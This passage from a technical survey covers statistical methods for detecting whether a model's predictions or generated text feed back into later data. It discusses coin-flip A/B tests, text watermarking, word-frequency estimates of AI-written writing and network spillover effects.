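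Halving the width of the bands delayed saturation. With f = 1, the checkerboard alternates between agreeing with the threshold classifier everywhere and contradicting it everywhere from one trial to the next. With f = 0.5, it contradicts the classifier on half of each side in every trial. Detection rose back to 100% when the classifier handled a quarter of the cases, but only to 12% when it handled half. Gower-Winter and colleagues also suggest giving all cases to the checkerboard at first and phasing in the model slowly. Neither remedy helps an organisation whose model has been running for years.

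### Comparing outcomes after a coin flip

A test for outcome performativity does not need a moving distribution, so it can still work once a model is performatively stable. Gower-Winter and Krempl formalised such a test for yes-or-no predictions under the name Outcome Performativity A/B Detection, or OPAB:

1. For each case, flip a fair coin and issue the prediction 0 or 1 accordingly.

2. Wait for the outcome, also 0 or 1, and record it.

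3. Count the four combinations of prediction and outcome, and compute

   χ² = Σ (O − E)²/E,

   where O is the observed count of a combination and E the count expected if both groups had the same outcome rate.

4. At the 5% level, conclude that predictions affect outcomes if χ² exceeds 3.84.

Both groups cover the same weeks, so a recession raises defaults in both. An organisation can also run the test before it has a model, while it is still collecting labels.

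A coin flip is needed because outcomes can differ between the groups formed by the model's own predictions even when those predictions have no effect. Suppose predictions affect no one, and 500 borrowers with steady jobs default at a rate of 5%, while 500 without steady jobs default at 25%. A sensible model predicts "default" for the second group. The two groups have 25 and 125 defaults, which gives a χ² of about 78. Their default risks differed before the model made any predictions, and a more accurate model would make the difference between the groups larger. A coin flip would put about 250 borrowers of each kind in each group, and both groups would default at about 15%.

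The dating site OkCupid ran a similar experiment on its own predictions. It gives each pair of users a match percentage, which was good at predicting who would get along. In *We Experiment On Human Beings!*, a post on the company's blog, co-founder Rudder (2014) describes the worry that the percentage might work only because users believed it. The company therefore told some 30% matches that they were 90% matches, and some 90% matches that they were 30% matches. It then measured whether a first message led to a conversation of at least four messages. CNNMoney's *OkCupid set up bad dates in 'an experiment'* (2014) gives the rates.

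| | Site showed 30% | Site showed 90% |
|---|---|---|
| True match 30% | 10% | 17% |
| True match 90% | 16% | 20% |

Among pairs who saw their true score, the rate was 10% for poor matches and 20% for good ones. Showing poor matches a high score raised their rate by 7 percentage points, and showing good matches a low score lowered theirs by 4. The displayed score therefore accounts for 4 to 7 of the 10 points between the two groups, depending on whether its effect is measured among good or poor matches. The comparison is fair only if OkCupid chose the misinformed pairs at random. Even then, a high score also prompted more people to send a first message, so the pairs in which someone sent one may have differed between the groups.

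### How many cases the test needs

Let α₀ and α₁ be the outcome rates after a prediction of 0 and of 1, with N cases in each group. If the counts come out exactly as these rates imply, the test statistic is

χ² = 2N(α₀ − α₁)² / (2s − s²), where s = α₀ + α₁.

Gower-Winter and Krempl set this equal to the critical value of 3.84 and solve for N:

N = 3.84 × (2s − s²) / (2(α₀ − α₁)²).

Suppose 10% of borrowers default after a "low risk" prediction and 12% after a "high risk" one. Then s is 0.22, the numerator 2s − s² is 0.3916, and the denominator is 2 × 0.02² = 0.0008. The formula gives about 1,880 borrowers per group, or 3,760 in total.

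Gower-Winter and Krempl present 1,880 borrowers per group as the minimum for reliable detection, but that sample size gives a power of only about 50%. The true difference then equals the critical value. Chance makes the observed difference smaller than the true one about half the time, so about half of all tests would miss the effect. For 80% power, the true difference has to be 2.8 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96, as in the noise regression. Replacing 3.84 with 2.8² = 7.84 raises the requirement to about 3,840 borrowers per group.

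An organisation often has a fixed number of cases, and some effects need more cases than that to detect. Gower-Winter and Krempl call the set of these effects a region of indistinguishability. With 1,000 cases per group and a rate of 10% after one prediction, the region covers every rate from about 7.5% to 12.8% after the other prediction. With 10,000 cases per group, its upper end falls to about 10.9%. In simulations with 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 cases per group, such a band of undetected effects appeared around the line α₀ = α₁ and narrowed as the groups grew. An effect exactly on the region's boundary has an even chance of detection. For 80% power with 1,000 cases per group, the second rate would have to reach about 14%.

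The researchers also added artificial effects to six real datasets, including medical records and census data, and ran the test on a tenth of each. The breast cancer data have only 569 rows, which left fewer than 30 patients per group, and the test missed many effects there that it would have found in a larger set. They compared OPAB with a 2020 method by George Adam and colleagues, which checks whether a deployed model's true positive rate has changed since training. That method was less consistent even when it used the whole dataset. If only wrong predictions change outcomes, an accurate model rarely produces an effect to detect. The 2020 method also compares two periods, so intrinsic drift can distort its results. Gower-Winter and Krempl had to rebuild the method from its written description, so their version may differ from the original.

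### Clicks on a fashion site

To test on real outcomes, Gower-Winter and Krempl needed records of randomly assigned predictions. They used the Open Bandit Dataset, which comes from the Japanese fashion site ZOZOTOWN. Saito, Matsutani and colleagues (2020) released it in *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* so that researchers could study how well logged data predict the performance of a different recommender. In part of the data, recommended items appeared at random on the left, in the centre or on the right of the page. Gower-Winter and Krempl dropped the items shown in the centre, treated left or right as the prediction, and took a click as the outcome.

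Position had a significant effect on clicks for men's items (p = 0.014) but not for women's (p = 0.87). The effect on men's items was tiny, with a correlation of 0.004 between position and clicks. The researchers then drew 1,000 random samples of various sizes from each dataset. The test detected the effect in 9.4% of samples of 10,000 men's recommendations and in 52.3% of samples of 100,000. For women's items, the rate never exceeded 4.2%.

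These rates are limited evidence of the test's accuracy, because nobody knows whether position really matters for men's items and not for women's. The researchers treated the result on the full data as the truth and measured how often samples reproduced it. If the result for men's items were a false alarm, large samples would still tend to reproduce it. The data also concern layout, so they show that the procedure runs on real clicks, but not that a model's prediction ever changed an outcome.

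Clicks were rare, so Gower-Winter and Krempl repeated the exercise after discarding most of the recommendations that nobody clicked. The detection rate for men's items at a sample size of 1,000 rose from 5% to 23.4%. An organisation planning an experiment can't save effort this way, though, because it has to show all the recommendations to find out which ones people click.

### Influence the coin flip can miss

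OPAB compares averages over everyone in the test. Suppose that when borrowers are labeled "high risk", half of them get helpful advice, which lowers their default rate from 10% to 5%, and the other half are charged a higher interest rate, which raises theirs from 10% to 15%. The average default rate is then 10% under either label, and the test will not find a difference however many borrowers it includes. Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge that a negative result therefore does not show that predictions have no effect, though a positive result is still valid.

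If the bank knew which borrowers belonged to which half, it could test each half separately. For the half whose defaults rise, the formula gives 336 borrowers per label, again at 50% power. But a bank that tests many subgroups will find some differences by chance, so it must use a stricter threshold for each test. Statistical models can also estimate how the effect varies with the features, though Gower-Winter and Krempl warn that the results depend on the choice of model and its settings.

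Outcomes may take years to arrive, so the bank can either wait or test only the loans whose outcomes it already knows. Early results can mislead in either direction. A higher interest rate might only hasten defaults that would have happened anyway, in which case an early test would find an effect on the default rate that later disappears. Or the extra cost might strain borrowers gradually, in which case an early test would find no effect.

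The result also depends on how people treat the predictions. If loan officers learn that a coin flip determines the labels, they may stop acting on them, and the test will find no effect even though the deployed model's labels, which officers trust, could have a large one.

A positive result also doesn't show how much of a past change the model caused. Suppose the default rate has risen from 9% to 12% since the bank deployed its model. In the test, a "high risk" label adds 2 percentage points to a borrower's chance of default, and the model gives this label to 30% of borrowers. Compared with labelling everyone "low risk", the model's labels add 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 points to the default rate. If the effect is the same for all borrowers, the other 2.4 points must have other causes, perhaps the economy or a change in who applies.

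### Deliberately wrong predictions

Both tests involve issuing predictions that the organisation has reason to think are wrong. If the two classes are equally common, a prediction made by coin flip is wrong half the time. Wrong predictions hardly matter when they decide where a jacket appears on a web page, but in medicine they can cause harm, and that harm can be the effect the test is trying to detect.

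Suppose that a prediction of death leads doctors to offer palliative instead of curative care. Half of all patients would survive with curative care, but one in ten of these would die with palliative care. Survival is then 50% after a prediction of survival and 45% after a prediction of death. For a 50% chance of detecting this effect, the formula gives 766 patients per group, and about 38 patients would die because they were randomly assigned a prediction of death. For 80% power, about 78 would die for this reason.

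In general, the expected number of people harmed is the size of one group times the difference in outcomes. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the required group size, so the number harmed roughly doubles. Detecting a smaller effect is therefore expected to harm more people, even though each person runs a smaller risk.

A test can limit the harm by randomizing only borderline cases, where the model is least certain and a doctor might reasonably choose either treatment, but its result then holds only for those cases. Such tests also raise the question of consent. OkCupid told users their correct match percentage after its experiment had ended, and Rudder defended the experiment by saying that every website experiments on its users. One reader replied that showing people false scores, unlike testing two page designs, was lying to them, and proposed an independent review board. Another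 wrote that she had turned men down because she trusted the percentages.

Gower-Winter and Krempl argue that when effects are subtle and experiments are too costly or unethical, it may be inappropriate to deploy a model at all unless some method can detect its influence without intervention. Such methods usually need more data. A model that handles millions of cases can do a great deal of harm in total, even if its effect is too small to find in thousands of cases and does little harm to any one person. An effect of half a percentage point would change the outcomes of 5,000 people in every million.

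## Recognising a language model's own text when it returns as data

When people post machine translations or chatbot answers online, the developer may collect its own model's text for the next round of training. Venugopal, Uszkoreit and colleagues studied this problem at Google in *Watermarking the Outputs of Structured Prediction* (2011). Google trained its translation system on web pages with the same content in two languages, and they searched the source code of such pages for plug-ins that translate a site automatically. Pages with these plug-ins supplied 50.6% of the Tagalog content paired with English, 44.5% of the Hindi and 41.9% of the Galician.

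The developers of a machine translation system watermarked its translations so that they could recognise them later. The system produced 100 candidate translations of each sentence. A secret hash function turned each candidate into a random-looking string of ones and zeros, and the system favoured candidates with many ones. In text from other sources, about half the digits are ones. To test a document, the developers hash its sentences and calculate the probability of getting at least as many ones by chance.

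Always choosing the candidate with the most ones would make the translations worse, so the researchers weighed the gain in ones against the loss in quality. For French, they accepted a drop of 0.2 points in BLEU, a score for overlap with human translations, and a test at the 5% level recognised 85% of the watermarked text. But when the whole sentence is hashed, changing one word changes all its digits. Hashing sequences of three to five words leaves most digits intact after a small edit, but it reduced the recognition rate to 77%. The researchers measured both rates on documents they had translated for the study, not on translations recovered from the web.

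A developer that knows both error rates can estimate how much of a collection is its own. If the test flags 85% of its own documents and 5% of all others, and π is the share of its own, the flagged share is

F = 0.85π + 0.05(1 − π).

If the test flags 21% of documents, π is 20%. Repeating the calculation every year would show whether the developer's own output makes up a growing share of the data. If people edit the translations before posting them, the test will flag fewer than 85% of them, and the estimate of π will be too low.

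### Counting favoured words

A modern language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) describes a common watermark for such models.

1. Before each new token, the software combines the previous k tokens with a secret key to seed a random number generator.

2. The generator selects a "green list" containing a fixed share γ of the vocabulary, for example a quarter.

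3. The software raises the score of every green token by a constant δ, which makes the model more likely to choose one.

4. To test a text, someone with the key rebuilds the green list at each position and counts the green tokens.

A person who writes without the model knows nothing of the lists and hits a green token about a quarter of the time. If S of N tokens are green, the p-value is

p = Pr(X ≥ S), where X follows a binomial distribution with N trials and probability γ.

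If 10 of a sentence's 20 tokens are green, when chance would give about five, the p-value is 0.014. This is weak evidence for a developer that screens a million sentences, because about 14,000 sentences written by people would have a p-value at least as low. If 50 of a paragraph's 100 tokens are green, the p-value is about 0.00000007.

Short texts therefore give the test little power, and editing or mixing reduces it further. Let g be the green share in untouched watermarked text, and m the share of tokens in the sample whose watermark has survived. The expected count then exceeds the chance level by about

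m(g − γ)√N / √(γ(1 − γ))

standard deviations. With g = 0.5, γ = 0.25 and 100 untouched tokens, this is 5.8. If only half the tokens still carry the watermark, it falls to 2.9, and the developer needs 400 tokens to get back to 5.8. If only a tenth do, it needs 10,000.

Paraphrasing lowers m quickly. With k = 2, each green list depends on the two previous tokens, so replacing one token affects three scores. If an editor replaces one token in five at random, only 0.8³, or 51%, of the scores stay intact. Rewriting every sentence leaves almost none intact. The watermark is also weak where the model had little choice of words, as in a quotation.

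With mixed data, the best test depends on where the copied text is. If one of ten 100-token documents is a copy, testing all ten together gives an expected excess of only 1.8 standard deviations, while testing the copy alone gives 5.8. If every document contains a few copied words, no single document is long enough to test alone, so the developer has to pool them.

### Traces in a model trained on watermarked text

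Sometimes a developer cannot inspect a dataset but can query a model trained on it. Sander and colleagues tested whether a model trained on watermarked text shows traces of the watermark. They used one of Meta's Llama models to write 100,000 instructions with answers, about 14 million tokens. They fine-tuned a second, older Llama model on data of this form, varying the watermarked share from 0 to 100%.

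The ordinary watermark test works poorly on the second model's output. The green lists for different contexts are unrelated, so the model can only have learned to favour green tokens after sequences it saw in training. The researchers therefore fed it watermarked text from the first model and checked whether each next token it predicted was green. When they could see only its written answers, they prompted it with the first model's instructions and scored mainly the sequences that the first model often produced. The table gives the p-values, with the watermarked share of the training data in brackets.

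| Access to the second model | Developer has the watermarked text used in training | Developer does not know which text was used |
|---|---|---|
| Full access | below 10⁻³⁰ (1%) | below 10⁻⁵ (5%) |
| Written answers only | below 10⁻¹⁰ (1%) | below 10⁻⁵ (10%) |

These tests need a lot of text. The researchers scored 225,000 tokens when they had full access to the model and 600,000, from roughly 10,000 queries, when they had only its answers. They also had to count each sequence only once and exclude sequences already in the prompt. Without these rules, the answers-only test gave an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰ even for a model that had never been trained on watermarked text, because repetition inflated the count.

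A small p-value shows that watermarked text was probably in the training data, but not how much. With the same data, raising the learning rate tenfold lowered the typical p-value from about 10⁻³² to 10⁻⁵⁸, because the model fitted its training text more closely. Longer watermark windows weakened the trace left in the model. In an experiment on text in the style of Wikipedia, the p-value rose from about 10⁻⁴⁴ with a window length of k = 1 to 0.04 with k = 4, although the watermark was about equally easy to detect in the training text itself.

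Later training can also weaken the trace. When Sander and colleagues fine-tuned a model a second time on human-written text, the typical p-value rose from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) found that models can learn to write watermarked text themselves but lose the ability when fine-tuned on normal text. A model that tests negative may therefore still have learned from the developer's output at an earlier stage.

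### Estimating the share of AI-written text without a watermark

If the text has no watermark, or the developer lacks the key, it has to rely on differences in wording. Software that classifies individual documents as human or AI-written is unreliable, so *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024) estimates the AI-written share of a whole collection instead. It applies the method to peer reviews for AI conferences. The researchers gave a language model the instructions that human reviewers receive and had it write reviews. They compared these with older reviews by people to estimate how often each group uses each word, which gave them a probability P(x) for a text x if a person wrote it and Q(x) if a model did. Their estimate of the AI-written share α is the value that maximises

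Σᵢ ln[(1 − α)P(xᵢ) + αQ(xᵢ)].

They then checked the method on mixtures with a known share.

The frequency of a single word can be used to estimate how much of a collection a model wrote. Suppose "pivotal" appears in 5% of sentences by people and 20% of sentences by the model. If it appears in 8% of sentences in a new collection, the model wrote an estimated (8 − 5)/(20 − 5) = 20% of the collection's sentences. The full method combines the evidence from many words.

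Both reference distributions can be wrong. The AI reference is uncertain because nobody knows which models and prompts people used. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) cites two studies that made different choices and estimated shares of 35% and 18% for the same computer-science abstracts from early 2024. The human baseline can also mislead. If researchers in some field already used "pivotal" in 8% of their sentences, the calculation above would give an estimate of 20% AI-written text where there was none. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (2026) checks for this error by estimating the share in each country and field twice, once with a common human baseline and once with the group's own. It also applies the method to publications from 2021, before ChatGPT, where a large estimated share would be a false alarm.

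### Excess words

Another approach compares current word use with past word use, so it needs no AI-written samples. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 15 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024. In an earlier version, *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (2024), they drew a straight line through each word's frequency in 2021 and 2022 and extended it to 2024. "Delves" was 28 times as common as this trend predicted. The share of abstracts containing "potential" was 4.5 percentage points higher than predicted, which suggests that language models had processed at least 4.5% of abstracts. In the published version, they combined many such words and estimated that the share processed by language models was at least 13.5% in 2024.

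The trend line accounts for words that were already becoming more common, but it assumes they would have kept rising at the same pace. To see how often word frequencies jump without language models, Kobak and colleagues repeated the calculation for every year from 2013. Before the Covid pandemic, no word exceeded its predicted frequency by more than one percentage point. The pandemic brought large jumps, but almost all were in words about the pandemic itself, such as "lockdown". The words that jumped in 2024 were mostly verbs and adjectives that fit any topic. A new research subject can't easily explain that pattern, though a fashion in academic style could.

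The 13.5% is a lower bound because AI-assisted abstracts need not contain any of the chosen words. Holzwarth and colleagues tightened it. Let q be the observed share of papers that contain a word, h the share expected without language models, a the share among AI-assisted papers, and β the proportion of papers that are AI-assisted. Then

q = (1 − β)h + βa, so β = (q − h)/(a − h) ≥ (q − h)/(1 − h),

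because a cannot exceed 1. In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, against 33% expected from the trend of 2018 to 2022. The older method would give 17% as the lower bound, and the new one gives 0.17/0.67 = 25%. The researchers then counted papers with at least one word from a large set. Almost every AI-assisted paper contains one, so a is close to 1 and the bound is close to β itself.

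Among 1.2 million open-access biomedical papers, an estimated 77% of those from 2025, and 89% of those from December, showed signs of AI assistance. One edited paragraph is enough for a paper to count, so 89% is not the share of text that models wrote. For random 255-word passages from December papers, the estimate was 68% in discussion sections and 32% in methods sections.

The estimate depends on h, the share of papers that would contain a word from the set if nobody used a language model, which cannot be observed after 2022. Suppose the trend predicts an h of 60%, and 92% of papers contain such a word. The estimate is then 0.32/0.40 = 80%. But if unaided authors had picked up these words from their reading, raising the true h to 70%, the correct figure would be 0.22/0.30 = 73%. Holzwarth and colleagues expect such changes in people's vocabulary to be smaller and slower than the effect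 of direct editing. Their figures also roughly agree with a mid-2025 survey in which over 70% of respondents said they used language models for writing. This agreement is strong evidence of widespread use, but a survey of users cannot confirm an estimate as precise as 89%.

A change in the mix of authors can also look like a change in how people write, as *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) notes in a study of a computing conference. In Holzwarth and colleagues' data, authors from countries where most people are not native English speakers used the marker words much less before 2023 than authors from English-speaking countries did. By 2025 they used them almost as often, and an estimated 72% of their papers were AI-assisted, compared with 37% of papers from English-speaking countries. If journals had instead begun publishing more authors from English-speaking countries, the overall frequency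 of these words would have risen even if nobody had used a model.

The choice of marker words also needs checking. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) tracked 80 suspected marker words in journals from the publisher MDPI. "Underscores" appeared in 0.8% of articles in 2021 and 22.8% in 2025. But "thus", "moreover" and "furthermore", which ChatGPT had suggested as typical of language models, became less common.

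Similar shifts have appeared outside science. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) compared news from 2020–2021 and 2023–2024. Words that models favour became 15.1% more common on average, while matched comparison words became 4.5% less common, though the favoured words declined in eight languages. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) examined nearly 150,000 press releases by members of the US Congress and found a broad rise in em dashes in 2025. It lists staff turnover and a new political climate as other possible causes. The timing is another reason for caution, because the rise began more than two years after ChatGPT's release and could coincide with many other events.

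### Copied text and changed habits

Word counts cannot distinguish text that a model wrote from text by people who have adopted its style. A watermark can, because it makes the model favour "green" words chosen with a secret key. People who start to write "delve" after reading many chatbot answers do not have the key, so they use green words no more often than chance predicts. Filtering out watermarked text would therefore remove text copied from the model but leave text by people who have come to write like it.

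Researchers have studied speech to look for changes in people's own word use. Speakers can't paste in a model's sentence, although they may read from a script that a model helped write. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* that words such as "significant" had become more common in the abstracts of machine-learning papers and in about 1,000 conference talks.

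In *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) analysed 22.1 million words of unscripted conversation from 17 science and technology podcasts, comparing recordings made mostly in 2019–2021 with others from 2023–2025. Use of 20 words that language models favour rose by about 23% on average, and use of their synonyms by a statistically insignificant 3%. However, "realm" and "crucial" fell significantly, and the rise of "align" may reflect more talk about aligning AI with human values. Anderson and colleagues leave the cause open because many of these words were already becoming more common before 2022.

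In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) addressed the earlier trend. Their data, since extended to April 2026, now includes 824,634 podcast episodes that a classifier judged to be unscripted. For each word that ChatGPT favours, they built a synthetic control, a weighted average of words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids. They chose the weights so that the control matched the favoured word's monthly use, including any rise, before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

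In science and technology podcasts, "delve" appeared in about 44% more episodes than its control predicted 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release (95% confidence interval 22 to 63%). The rise was 31% in business podcasts, while use in sports podcasts fell slightly. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 increased. The researchers also repeated the analysis using each of 28 earlier months as a false release date. On average, the favoured words showed almost no acceleration after those dates, which is evidence against the explanation that their use was already accelerating before the release.

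Scripted speech remains a possible source of error, because the classifier was wrong about 10% of the time when tested. If one in ten of the remaining episodes was scripted, and "delve" had become 5.4 times as common in those alone, its overall frequency would have risen by 44%. A 5.4-fold increase is not implausible, given the 28-fold excess of "delves" in biomedical abstracts. ChatGPT may also have changed how often people use the control words, in which case they would no longer show what would have happened without it.

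An experiment by Yakura and colleagues avoids both problems. They had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random for each participant. After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. Participants used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 people had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary. Random assignment rules out earlier trends and personal taste as explanations, as it did in the coin-flip test. The experiment shows that people can pick up a model's words, but it covers only one session, so it doesn't show how long they keep using them.

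People can also come to use a model's favoured words less than they otherwise would. By the last six months of the podcast data, "delve" was 15% below its control in science and technology and 35% below in a sample of all categories. The decline began around mid-2024, when the word had become known as a sign of AI writing and OpenAI was replacing the model that overused it. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed above their controls. In biomedical abstracts, "delve" fell from about 22 uses per million words in 2024 to 15 in early 2025, according to Anderson and colleagues, while Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that the share of AI-assisted abstracts rose from 31% in 2024 to 53% in 2025. A developer that tracked only "delve" would have concluded that models were influencing its data less, just as their use was spreading.

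## When the influence is not observed

The tests described so far rely on a record that connects a model's output to later data, such as the predictions, the added noise or the key to a watermark. Organisations often lack part of this record, and the missing part determines which tests they can still use.

### Gaps in the record

An organisation may have kept the outcomes but not the predictions. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that benchmark datasets rarely include predictions. If the organisation still has the old model and the features as they were at the time, it can recompute any deterministic prediction and compare people on either side of a cutoff. It can recreate noise or coin flips only if it saved the random numbers or the seed that produced them; otherwise it can't run the noise regression or OPAB. To make a comparison with people the model never affected, it needs only a list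 of those people. A watermark test requires the text and the key, but no log.

A bank may have logged every label without knowing which ones loan officers read. It should then compare all borrowers by their randomly assigned label, including those whose officer never looked. Dropping unread labels could bias the comparison if, for example, officers look up only "high risk" borrowers who already worry them. Including everyone avoids this bias but shrinks the measured difference. Suppose a "high risk" label raises the default rate from 10% to 12% when an officer reads it, and officers read half of the labels. The average difference falls from 2 percentage points to 1, and for 80% power the bank needs about 14,700 borrowers per label instead of 3,840. If the bank learns from a survey that officers read half of the labels, it can divide the difference by 0.5 to estimate the effect of a label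 when an officer reads it.

The action that followed a prediction may also be missing from the records. In Gower-Winter and Krempl's causal diagram, an arrow leads from the prediction to the outcome with no action in between. Randomising predictions can therefore reveal an effect whether it came through a higher interest rate, a phone call or an officer's tone. But the bank won't know which of these caused the defaults, so it can't tell what to change, or whether the result will hold once officers change their habits.

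A randomised test can detect influence through unknown channels only for people whose later data the organisation can link to their random assignment. If a "high risk" label leads a borrower to refinance with another lender and default there, the bank records a repaid loan, and its test results could suggest that the label prevents defaults. If the bank has to delete borrowers' identities before the outcomes arrive, it can't use a test that randomised labels for each borrower. If it had instead randomised the labelling method by town, across many towns, it could still compare the towns' totals.

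The influence of another organisation's model is harder to detect, because the bank's random noise usually doesn't affect that model's decisions. The bank can't separate the other model's effects from intrinsic drift, and customers it keeps away from its own model are still exposed to the other one. If the other organisation uses the bank's published predictions, however, the noise passes into its decisions too. For text, a developer can recognise only its own watermark. The word counts that researchers used on biomedical abstracts reflect the influence of every company's models but don't distinguish between them.

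If two banks buy the same credit model and one randomly relabels a "high risk" borrower as "low risk", the other will still treat the borrower as "high risk". The experiment then measures the effect of one bank's label, which may be much smaller than the effect of the shared model. To measure the shared model's effect, both banks would have to give each borrower the same random label.

### Spillover and randomisation by town

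A model can also change the data of people who never received its output. Suppose the users of a video platform watch 10 hours of cooking videos a month, and the platform starts recommending such videos to a random half of them. These users post the videos in group chats that everyone reads. A user's viewing is then

y = 10 + aT + bT̄,

where T is 1 for users who get recommendations and 0 for the others, and T̄ is the share of users who get them. If a = 0 and b = 1, both groups watch 10.5 hours. The difference between them is a, which is zero, although the recommendations have raised everyone's viewing by half an hour. Recommending the videos to everyone would raise it by a + b = 1 hour.

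Shared training data can have a similar effect, the symbiosis bias mentioned earlier. Brennan (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, found this bias in a large test on a global recommender system and simulated three remedies. The first assigns whole clusters of users to the same algorithm, the second trains each algorithm only on its own users' data, and the third divides the content as well as the users. All three reduced the bias to some extent, but separating the training data left each algorithm with less of it.

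The platform can capture spillover by randomising whole towns or markets. Users would watch 11 hours in towns where everyone gets recommendations and 10 hours in towns where nobody does, so the one-hour difference is the full effect, a + b. This works only if towns don't affect each other. They would if a single model retrained on data from all of them, so the platform would need a separate model for each group of towns.

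The price is a loss of power, because users in the same town tend to be alike. Let s be the standard deviation of individual viewing, m the number of users per town, and ρ the correlation between two users in the same town. The variance of a town's average is then

(s²/m)[1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The bracket is how many times more users the test needs than one that randomises individuals. If s is 5 hours and there is no spillover, a test that randomises individuals needs 392 users per group to detect an effect of 1 hour with 80% power. With 1,000 users per town and ρ = 0.05, the bracket is about 51, so a test that randomises towns needs about 20,000 users per group, or 20 towns.

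Measuring more users in each town would hardly help. With 10,000 per town, the platform would still need about 20 towns per group, because measuring more people doesn't reduce the differences between towns. A company with only ten markets, five per group, could reliably detect only effects of about 2 hours or more.

The platform could also treat half the users in some towns. Untreated users there would watch 10.5 hours, compared with 10 in towns without recommendations, and the half-hour difference would be the spillover.

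Any such design depends on knowing who can affect whom. *Sensitivity analysis for contamination in egocentric-network randomized trials with interference* considers trials that record each participant's contacts but miss some ties between different participants' networks. A contact recorded as unexposed may know someone else who received the treatment. These missing ties bias the usual estimates.

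### Manski's reflection problem

Without an experiment, an organisation might look for spillover in the way people's outcomes move together. Suppose a lending model has pushed some borrowers in a neighbourhood into default, and the bank wants to know whether this makes their neighbours default too. Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, an early version of an article from 1993, asked when data on people's behaviour can answer such questions. In its simplest form, his model is

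E(y | x, z) = βE(y | x) + γz,

where y is a person's outcome, x defines the person's group, and z is a characteristic that affects the outcome directly. The number β is the strength of the group's influence. Averaging both sides over the group gives, for any β other than 1,

E(y | x) = γE(z | x) / (1 − β).

The group's average thus reflects its own members' characteristics, and Manski calls the resulting difficulty the reflection problem.

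For example, let z be the local unemployment rate, which is the same for everyone in a neighbourhood. The average outcome is 2z if defaults don't spread (β = 0) and γ = 2, but also if they do spread, with β = 0.5 and γ = 1. No amount of data of this kind can distinguish the two cases, yet a lending model would affect them differently. If higher interest rates directly add 1 percentage point to everyone's default rate, the total increase is 1 point when β is 0 and 2 points when β is 0.5.

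Manski assumes that the researcher knows the groups and that they don't differ in unobserved ways. Even under these favorable assumptions, identification fails if the group determines z, as in the example. It also fails if z is unrelated to the group, because all groups then have the same average. It can succeed if z and the group are moderately related.

A researcher who doesn't know which groups influence people can't infer those groups from behaviour. In one of Manski's examples, the same school records fit two opposite claims. One is that students' achievement only reflects the average among students of the same ability and ethnicity, and that ability has no direct effect. The other is that their group's achievement doesn't affect them.

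The influence may be identifiable if people respond to last year's average and the process has not yet settled, but Manski warns that researchers rarely have evidence for the delay they assume. Friendship networks can also help, because people have different sets of friends. If a friend's friend affects someone only through the friend in between, a linear model is usually identifiable. This assumes that no hidden similarity determines who becomes friends with whom.

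### Influence or prior similarity

*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) examines what happens when hidden similarity does affect friendships. In its example, two friends, Ian and Joey, both jump off a bridge. Joey may have inspired Ian to jump. They may have become friends because both seek thrills, an example of homophily, the tendency of similar people to become friends. Or they may both have jumped because the bridge was collapsing.

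They assume that an unrecorded trait, such as thrill-seeking, affects both friendships and later behaviour, and that people influence each other only through behaviour and only along recorded ties. Joey's past behaviour is then evidence about his trait. Because Joey and Ian are friends, Joey's trait is evidence about Ian's, which affects what Ian does next. Joey's past behaviour therefore helps predict what Ian will do, whether or not Joey influences him.

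This link remains even if the researcher adjusts for Ian's past behaviour or assumes that all the relations are linear. To remove it, the researcher would have to record everything through which the trait affects either behaviour or friendships. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) points out that such data are very expensive to collect and that existing network datasets are unlikely to contain them.

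Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler proposed a check in a 2007 study of obesity among friends. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian, influence should run mainly from Joey to Ian, whereas a shared environment should affect both equally. Shalizi and Thomas simulated 400 people who had no influence on each other but tended to name friends who were similar to them and close to the average. In about 77% of 5,000 runs, the apparent influence was stronger from the named friend to the person who named them, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

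The opposite error is also possible. In another of their simulations, people started with random choices and then copied their friends, who mostly shared a fixed trait with them. The choices became associated with the trait, although the trait did not affect them, and the direction of the association reversed over time. Likewise, if a model's influence spreads among friends, an organisation could mistake it for a difference between social groups that is unrelated to the model.

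Some results look more encouraging. In *Can longitudinal generalized estimating equation models distinguish network influence and homophily?*, regressions on simulated groups of 30 people detected influence every time it was present and falsely detected it in about 7% of runs where it was absent. This held whether or not people chose friends of similar weight. But the researchers had recorded everyone's weight, so the objection about hidden traits still applies.

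The network may reveal hidden traits, since similar people cluster together. *Estimating Causal Peer Influence in Homophilous Social Networks by Inferring Latent Locations* (Shalizi and McFowland, 2016) proved that researchers can estimate these traits from the pattern of ties if the network follows one of two standard models. Adjusting for the estimated traits then gives the right estimate of influence in large samples, if the effects are additive. *A Bayesian Approach to Estimate Causal Peer Influence* (Um, 2024) extended the approach to several networks and nonlinear effects. Both methods can fail if a trait influences friendships in ways that the assumed network model doesn't allow.

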